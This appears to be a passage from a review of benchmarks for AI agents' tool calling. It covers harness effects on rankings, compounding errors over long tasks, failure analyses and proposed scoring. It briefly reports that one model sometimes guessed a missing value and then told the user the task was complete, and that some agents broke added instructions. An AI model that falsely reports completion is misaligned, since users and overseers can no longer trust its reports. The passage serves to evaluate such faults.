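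Splitting the variance as Zhang and colleagues did gives a very different result here. For the four models in the middle of the table (the two DeepSeek models, HY4-Preview and GLM-5.3-Flash), differences between models account for about 18 squared points, the interaction between model and harness for 13, and the harness itself for less than 1. The exact values are not important, because these models are less evenly matched than Zhang and colleagues' three and chance adds to every part. But the harness had little effect on the average score, even though it changed particular models' scores.

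The choice of harness did affect cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash, an attempt in Claude Code cost three to four times as much as one in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in success (41 of 90 attempts compared with 36). Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, OpenCode 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent 800. The simplest harness, mini-SWE-agent, was not always the cheapest to run. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it used the most tokens and needed 141 steps on average, compared with 104 in Claude Code.

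### Twelve models on everyday tool use

Results on software repair may not apply to other kinds of tool calling. Yang and colleagues tested tool calling more directly in MultiVerse, their benchmark of simulated online services. A typical task offers about 150 tools from six services, and its reference solution takes 17 calls. Some tasks add instructions about how the agent should work, such as the order of its actions. Others require the agent to ask the simulated user a question.

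Twelve models attempted 396 tasks in a bare harness, which is a simple loop, and in four harnesses that people use for everyday work: Hermes, OpenCode, OpenHands and OpenClaw. Every combination ran three times, for 71,280 attempts in total. The tasks, the tools behind them and the checkers stayed the same. Each attempt could use up to 320 model calls, so the limit is unlikely to have affected many results. One other difference was that the bare harness puts a task's special instructions in the system prompt, while the others put them in the first user message.

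On average, models scored 0.05 points lower in the four harnesses than in the bare one. Overall rankings were stable. Of 264 comparisons between pairs of models, 251 had the same order as in the bare harness. None of the twelve models moved more than two places overall, but models moved by up to four places within a single type of task.

The effect on some models was much larger than the average effect. On tasks that require the model to ask the user a question, switching from the bare harness to OpenHands raised Claude Sonnet 5's score by 10.3 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 10.7, which changed the gap between them by 21 points. Sonnet 5's score rose and Opus 4.6's fell in all three runs.

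These two differences are probably too large to be due to chance, even though comparing four harnesses with the bare one, for 12 models and four types of task, gives 192 differences, a few of which will look large by chance. Two runs with the same model and harness disagreed on 21.7% of tasks, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.7 points for the difference between two three-run averages on 100 tasks. A difference of 10 points is almost four times that, and chance would produce one that large somewhere among 192 comparisons in only a few percent of such studies.

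Changing the harness altered the outcomes of individual tasks only slightly more often than rerunning the same one. The bare harness and another harness disagreed on 24.7% of tasks, 3 percentage points more than two runs of the same harness did. As with the coding tasks, most of these changes would also occur without a harness swap.

The same harness can help a model on one task and hurt it on another. OpenClaw encourages the model to search, and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes found evidence in it that it missed in the bare harness. But in one task where only the user had the missing information, GPT-5.6 Sol made more than 150 calls in OpenClaw looking for it, while in the bare harness it asked the user. A ranking from OpenClaw alone would therefore reflect both a model's ability to use tools and its response to OpenClaw's advice about searching.

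### Why the results disagree

UniACE changed the checkers, tools and environments along with the harness, whereas Liu and Han kept the tasks and checkers fixed, as did Yang and colleagues. UniACE's reversals are evidence that rebuilding a benchmark can change a ranking, but how much of that change comes from the harness is unknown.

The age of the models explains some of the largest changes. Llama-2-70B's score depended heavily on how the harness prompted it to call tools. Most current models can follow several tool formats, which should make them less sensitive. But DeepSeek-V3.2 still lost 35.5 points on τ²-Bench's retail tasks, so age is not a complete explanation. Training can also tie a newer model to one harness. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from a single harness lost up to 29 points in another, while the original models varied far less. A shared harness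 puts such models at a disadvantage.

Whether a harness suits the task matters more than the type of task. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's 34-point gaps come from comparing a programming harness with a general-purpose one, whereas Liu and Han compared three programming harnesses. Service tasks with a simulated customer do give a harness more ways to interfere than software repairs do, and MultiVerse's largest effects include tasks where the agent has to question the user. But MultiVerse's overall ranking hardly changed, even though it also consists of tool-use tasks.

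A poor adapter, the code that connects a harness to a benchmark, can produce an even larger difference. Liu and Han cite a test in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. Their own test had no internet access, so they had to install a program that OpenCode's search tools normally download. Yang and colleagues repaired faults that stopped some models from working in certain harnesses. Without such repairs, both studies would probably have found larger harness effects, but these would have come partly from poor connections.

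Single runs add false reversals, especially between models with close scores, and are a likely reason for the smallest reversals in UniACE. Zhang and colleagues repeated their runs, but their 100 tasks are too few to rank three nearly equal models. Rankings are steadier with more tasks or more varied models. In Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark that Liu and Han discuss, scores differed by 4.9 points across five harnesses with the same model, and by 16.8 points across twelve models in the same harness. Most of those were also single runs, but chance is much less likely to change the order of the best and worst models when they are 16.8 points apart.

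### What a ranking in one harness means

In a separate position paper, Zhu and colleagues distinguish three questions about model scores. If two models score 62 and 58 in the same setup, the first is better in that setup. If each model runs in a harness tuned for it, the same scores compare two complete products. The third question is whether the first model would also win under other conditions, and answering it requires tests under those conditions.

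A developer who has already chosen a harness only needs to compare models in that harness. Someone who wants to know which model is generally better at tool calling needs results from several harnesses. Zhang and colleagues suggest testing at least two models in two harnesses, with the same tasks and settings. This minimum of four runs can reveal an interaction between model and harness, but can't distinguish it from chance. Liu and Han's results suggest rerunning each combination once, which raises the minimum to eight runs.

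## What separate tests of separate skills miss

A model can rank first on a benchmark in every harness even if the benchmark tests only part of an agent's job. *ToLeaP* divides tool use into four skills that researchers usually test separately: planning, choosing a tool, making the call and writing the reply. Yang and colleagues describe a MultiVerse task that needs all four. A user asks her agent to reply to her husband's email and reschedule that evening's family dinner. A standing instruction also requires the agent to send him a short text after replying, asking him to check his email.

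Planning means working out the steps and their order: find the email, reply to it, then send the text. Choosing a tool means picking the function that replies to an existing message instead of the one that starts a new one. Making the call means filling in the right message, recipient and wording. Writing the reply to the user means accurately reporting what the agent has done.

The agent also has to notice that the new time isn't in any of the user's apps, and ask her for it. A test of a single skill normally supplies everything the model needs, so a model could do well on all four skills and still fail this task by guessing a time.

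### The argument against separate scores

The table sets out the steps of *ToLeaP*'s argument and what the paper offers for each.

| Step | Support in the paper |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks test the four skills in isolation | Examples of benchmarks and a survey |
| The skills depend on one another | Assertion |
| Training a model to make better calls can weaken its general grasp of language, and with it the other skills | Two earlier works |
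| A better score on one skill can therefore hide a loss in another | Inference from the steps above |

The argument is plausible, but *ToLeaP* has no experiment designed to test it, and none of the metrics it describes scores the final reply. Its results do allow a useful comparison between Llama-3.1-8B and ToolACE-8B, which is the same model after further training on tool calls. Differences between the two should reflect that training.

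| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | ToolACE-8B |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL Live, overall | 61.1% | 78.6% |
| SealTools, parameters | 78.5% | 85.8% |
| TaskBench, links between tools | 25.8% | 3.8% |
| T-Eval, planning in text | 81.5% | 48.9% |
| T-Eval, planning in JSON | 60.3% | 77.1% |
| T-Eval, reviewing results | 77.0% | 23.0% |
| API-Bank | 44.5% | 2.5% |

Someone who looked only at BFCL and SealTools would see a clear improvement and miss large losses elsewhere. Eight of T-Eval's 11 scores fell. The argument predicts this pattern, but the cause may be different. Planning scores fell in text but rose in JSON, and a model that had lost the ability to plan should do worse in both. ToolACE-8B also scores zero on T-Eval's test of following instructions in text, so it may write calls in the format it was trained on, whatever format is requested. A later model in the series, also based on Llama-3.1-8B, scores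 79.9% on BFCL Live and 42.5% on API-Bank, so a model can get better at calls without such a loss.

The BFCL gain is also narrower than it looks. Judging from the percentages, the Live part has 2,251 items, and ToolACE-8B gets 394 more of them right. Of those 394, 353 are irrelevance items, which need no call. Its score on simple Live calls fell slightly, from 74.4% to 73.3%.

Other evidence goes against a trade-off. Liang and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-8B on 979 examples each. After training only on single calls, the model chose every tool correctly in 51.9% of tasks with several calls, up from 22.7%. In longer conversations, its share of correctly chosen tools rose from 25.8% to 38.5%. Training on whole conversations raised the conversation score more, to 44.4%, so specialisation matters, but every kind of training improved both scores. In tasks with several calls, the share of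 calls with both the right tool and exactly the right arguments also rose, from 38.1% to at least 54.9%. The experiment didn't score planning or writing separately, so those skills might still have suffered.

Separate tests exposed ToolACE-8B's losses, but they mislead readers who treat any one of them as a measure of the whole job.

### How small errors add up

Single-call scores can also mislead because long tasks give a model more chances to fail. If a model makes each call correctly with probability p, and errors are independent and never repaired, then:

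probability of completing n calls without an error = pⁿ

For the 17 calls in MultiVerse's median reference solution, 95% accuracy per call gives a probability of 0.95¹⁷, or about 42%.

| Accuracy per call | 5 calls | 17 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 17% |
| 95% | 77% | 42% |
| 98% | 90% | 71% |
| 99% | 95% | 84% |

Success rates of 95% and 98% on single calls differ by 3 points, but over 17 calls the gap grows to 29 points. Small gaps near the top of a single-call benchmark could therefore matter a lot.

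In MultiVerse, the best combination of model and harness succeeded in 70.0% of attempts, and the average was 49.2%. Under the formula, those success rates would require accuracies of 97.9% and 95.9% per call. But the paper doesn't report accuracy per call, and there are good reasons to doubt both of the formula's assumptions.

Agents can repair mistakes. If a model notices and corrects a share r of its wrong calls before they do harm, each step succeeds with probability:

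p + (1 − p) × r

If p is 95% and the agent repairs half of its errors (r = 50%), 97.5% of calls end up correct, and the probability of completing all 17 rises from 42% to 65%. Repairing 80% of the errors would raise it to 84%. However, an agent can repeat a failed search but can't take back an email or, in many shops, a refund. If 12 of the 17 calls are searches that the agent can repeat until they succeed and the other five are irreversible, the probability of completing all 17 is 0.95⁵, or 77%.

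Errors also tend to cluster in the same tasks. Suppose a model makes every call correctly in half of its tasks and 90% of calls correctly in the other half. Its average accuracy is still 95%, but it completes 58% of 17-call tasks, more than it would if the errors were spread evenly across tasks. In the extreme case, a model might completely misunderstand 5% of tasks and make every call correctly in the rest, and it would then complete 95% of tasks.

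Long tasks can also be harder than the formula suggests. Choosing the wrong directory early in a file task makes later calls fail, and facts become easier to miss as the history grows. If accuracy is 95% for the first five calls and 90% for the other 12, the probability of completing all 17 falls to 22%. A single-call test with a short prompt can't detect this decline.

*MCP-AgentBench*, by Guo, Xu and colleagues, allows a rough check of whether scores on single calls predict scores on chains of calls. It has 600 questions and 188 MCP tools. Some questions need one call, and others need a chain in which each call depends on the one before. An LLM judge marks the final answer to both kinds. On questions that used one server, ten models passed an average of 61.9% of the single-call questions and 51.0% of the chained ones when prompted with ReAct, a method in which the model writes out its reasoning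 between actions. Chains have at least two calls, so if each call succeeded independently at the model's single-call rate, the average on chains would be at most 39%.

The drop was smaller than that, probably because many failures happen once per task rather than once per call. For example, a model can misread the question or answer from memory instead of using a tool, and Guo and colleagues list both among the common errors. The questions in the two groups also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of chaining.

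### Good callers that fail long tasks

To find out how well single-call scores predict success on whole tasks, researchers can give the same models both kinds of test and compare the results. *ToLeaP* doesn't calculate a correlation, but its BFCL results contain the necessary scores. Ten models are within 3.4 points of each other on Non-Live single-turn calls, while their scores on multi-turn tasks range from 6.1% to 55.9%. Seven of them show the pattern:

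| Model | Single-turn calls | Multi-turn tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.1% | 47.6% |
| ToolACE-8B | 87.5% | 8.1% |
| ToolACE-2-8B | 87.5% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.8% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 85.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 85.2% | 13.3% |
| Watt-tool-70B | 84.9% | 55.9% |

A rank correlation measures how far two tests put models in the same order. If dᵢ is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests and n is the number of models, then:

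rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / [n × (n² − 1)]

A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated. Across the 16 models that got more than half of the single-turn calls right, the correlation is 0.71. Among the ten models with the highest single-turn scores, it is 0.18. Models that can't make single calls nearly always fail long tasks, but among models that can, the single-call score is a poor predictor of success on long tasks.

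These ten scores are so close that chance partly determines their order, and ten models are too few for a precise correlation. *ToLeaP*'s limit of 4,096 input tokens may also have lowered some multi-turn scores. Even allowing for these problems, the single-turn score is not useful for choosing between ToolACE-8B and Watt-tool-70B.

The results in *MCP-AgentBench* are similar. With ReAct, the rank correlation between single-call questions on one server and chained questions across several servers is 0.37. OpenAI's o3-mini rises from eighth place to second, while Claude 4 Sonnet falls from fourth to ninth. Each group has only 100 questions, so some of this movement is noise.

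Guo and colleagues claim that BFCL rankings can diverge substantially from experience in real use. For example, they say Claude 3.7 Sonnet can outperform GPT-4o on complex tasks with tools, citing reports that include usage rankings from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. This evidence is weak, since people also choose models for price and speed. In Guo and colleagues' own test with native calling, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 53.0% and GPT-4o scored 30.7%. But they don't compare BFCL's ranking with their own across all ten models, so the size of the divergence is unknown.

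A single-call test can also underestimate a model. With native calling, Claude 4 Sonnet passed 61% of the single-call questions with one server and 74% of those with several servers. Guo and colleagues explain that it often answered the simpler questions from memory, while the harder ones led it to use its tools.

### What goes wrong in long tasks

*ToLeaP* examines why models fail by reviewing the failed attempts on 200 of BFCL's multi-turn tasks. The most common problem was that the model missed information from earlier in the task. An attempt could have more than one problem, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.

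| Problem | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed earlier information | 71.1% | 77.2% |
| Wrong expectation of what an action would do | 19.4% | 27.5% |
| Poor or inflexible planning | 30.1% | 8.8% |

In one case, a model lost track of its current directory after two operations and then tried an action that was impossible there. In another, it carried out the steps of a flight booking in reverse order.

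The paper's text labels the three groups only as error types I, II and III. Its introduction identifies the largest group as missed information, but the other two rows of the table are less certain because they rely on the order of the paper's examples. It is also unclear how many failures each percentage represents. The paper's overall accuracies of 47.62% and 6.88% can't come from 200 tasks, since every score would then be a multiple of 0.5%, but they fit BFCL's full set of 800 multi-turn tasks.

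The team then added the missing information, such as the current directory, to the prompt just before the model needed it. With these hints, GPT-4o corrected 60.9% of its failures and Llama-3.1-8B corrected 52.4%. If the same rates applied to all 800 tasks and the hints never caused new failures, GPT-4o's score would rise from 48% to 80% and Llama's from 7% to 56%.

The models could evidently make many of the necessary calls once they had the relevant facts. An ordinary single-call test always supplies those facts, so it resembles the task with hints more than the original task. However, people who had already studied the failures wrote the hints, and may have done some of the planning for the models. The paper also doesn't report a rerun without hints, which would show how many failures a second attempt fixes by chance.

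*ToLeaP* offers another result as evidence that models don't transfer what they learn to new tools. ToolLLaMA, retrained from Llama-3.1-8B on more than 16,000 web interfaces, failed some BFCL questions about interfaces from the same marketplace. The paper reports the failure rate as 25.7%, or "28 out of 70", but 28 out of 70 is 40%. The correct count is probably 18, which gives 25.7% and fits the paper's earlier statement that the error rate exceeds 25%.

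Even with the right number, the result is weak evidence about transfer. The retrained model's overall scores on BFCL, SealTools and API-Bank are within half a point of the original Llama-3.1-8B's, so the training may have added little new ability to transfer.

### Questions not asked and instructions not followed

MultiVerse tests newer models on longer tasks and finds problems that accurate tool calls can't solve. Its multi-turn tasks depend on information that only the user has, yet Yang and colleagues found that the agent never consulted the user in 29.5% of attempts. Only 4.7% of those attempts succeeded, compared with 50.5% of attempts in which the user replied. The few successes usually happened because a default choice was right.

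Gemini 3.5 Flash consulted the user in 47.7% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 96.2%. But models that contact the user don't always ask a useful question. Claude Fable 5 asked for the missing information in only 22 of the 30 first messages reviewed. In some of the others, it had guessed a value and reported that the task was complete.

Some tasks came with added instructions about how to work. In 30.6% of failed attempts at these tasks, the agent met every requirement for the outcome and the final response but broke an added instruction, such as a required answer format. A state check alone would have passed many of these attempts.

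These rates don't show how often the same problems occur in everyday use. The task writers intended the need for clarification to be the main difficulty in the multi-turn tasks. For the tasks with added instructions, they started from something a reference model could do and added instructions meant to make it fail. The results are better evidence that current models have these weaknesses, to different degrees. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best on single-turn tasks with added instructions in all five harnesses. GPT-6 Astra did best, averaged over the harnesses, on tasks that required asking the user a question, so a ranking on one kind of task would have misled someone choosing a model for the other.

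### What separate tests do better

Whole-task tests also miss some faults. A needless search, for example, leaves the database unchanged, so an agent can waste time and money on every task without losing a point. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with When2Tool, a benchmark for the decision whether to call a tool at all.

When2Tool has 18 small environments with easy, medium and hard tasks. An easy task might be to name the capital of France, which a model should be able to do without a tool, while a hard one might be a question about an invented place, which it can't answer without one. Arithmetic tasks range from small sums to calculations with trillions. The researchers also ran every task without tools to check which ones a model could solve alone. All tools run locally, so there are no fees for outside services.

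With tools available and no special instruction, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Models told that tools were expensive skipped calls they needed as well as ones they didn't. For Qwen3-4B, cutting an average of one call per task lowered accuracy by 17.3 points on easy tasks and 42.4 on hard ones.

Sun and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model needed a tool, using the model's internal state just before it began its reply. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. When they used its prediction to write the first sentence of the reply, the number of calls fell by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7 points. They could measure this because the benchmark isolates one decision and controls its difficulty. The effect would be much harder to see in a task with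 17 calls and a simulated customer.

Deciding whether to call a tool is simpler in When2Tool than in real work. A customer-service agent should often look up a policy even if it can answer without doing so, because the policy may have changed.

Separate tests also help developers find a fault. In the experiments of Liang and colleagues, Qwen3-32B scored 8.3% for choosing every tool correctly across a whole conversation. The other seven models scored 0.0%, including the fine-tuned model that scored 93.0% on single-turn tasks. Those zeros can't rank the seven models or show where they went wrong. With partial credit, their scores ranged from 15.0% to 39.4%. The strict score is also harsher than a real task because it compares the calls with a fixed list, so an agent that makes a wrong call and then corrects it still fails.

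Separate tests also take much less compute and labor. A single-turn BFCL item takes one reply, whereas models in *MCP-AgentBench* averaged up to 140,300 tokens per question. MultiVerse needed 35 simulated services and about 300 people to write its tasks. Developers can run single-call tests far more often, such as on every new version of a model.

### Three results side by side

Vaghasiya and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps the diagnostic value of separate tests without losing sight of the whole task. Instead of one pass or fail, each attempt gets three results:

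result = (tool use, task completion, verified outcome)

The paper names these components but defines them only briefly. A natural reading is that the first covers whether the agent made the right calls, the second whether it did what the user wanted, and the third whether a check of the outcome confirms this. Some combinations would then point to particular problems:

| Right calls | Task completed | Outcome verified | Likely explanation |
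|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | The agent left something out, such as a question to the user |
| No | Yes | Yes | The agent repaired a mistake or found another valid route |
| Yes | Yes | No | The check may be wrong |
| No | No | Yes | The check may accept an agent that does nothing |

The last two rows match cases from their audit. In one, τ²-Bench rejected a correct total of $708, and in the other, an agent passed after processing neither of two returns. A single score hides both errors, while three results would at least reveal a contradiction to investigate.

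Vaghasiya and colleagues don't report any model's results in this form. For their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, they publish how many tasks passed the state checks, how many passed overall and how many the experts judged successful, but no separate score for the calls. For GPT-4o-mini, the three counts are 58, 58 and 64 out of 70.

The proposal also leaves open who decides whether the agent completed the task. Experts are slow and expensive, and an LLM judge can make the same mistake as the check it is supposed to correct. The three results would be most useful for a sample of attempts that people review by hand.

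Evaluations should also report recovery separately. Tool-Veritas records first-attempt successes and successes after a repair separately, but the paper doesn't publish the two totals. With those totals, a reader could estimate how often agents repair their mistakes and use that rate as r in the calculation for long tasks.
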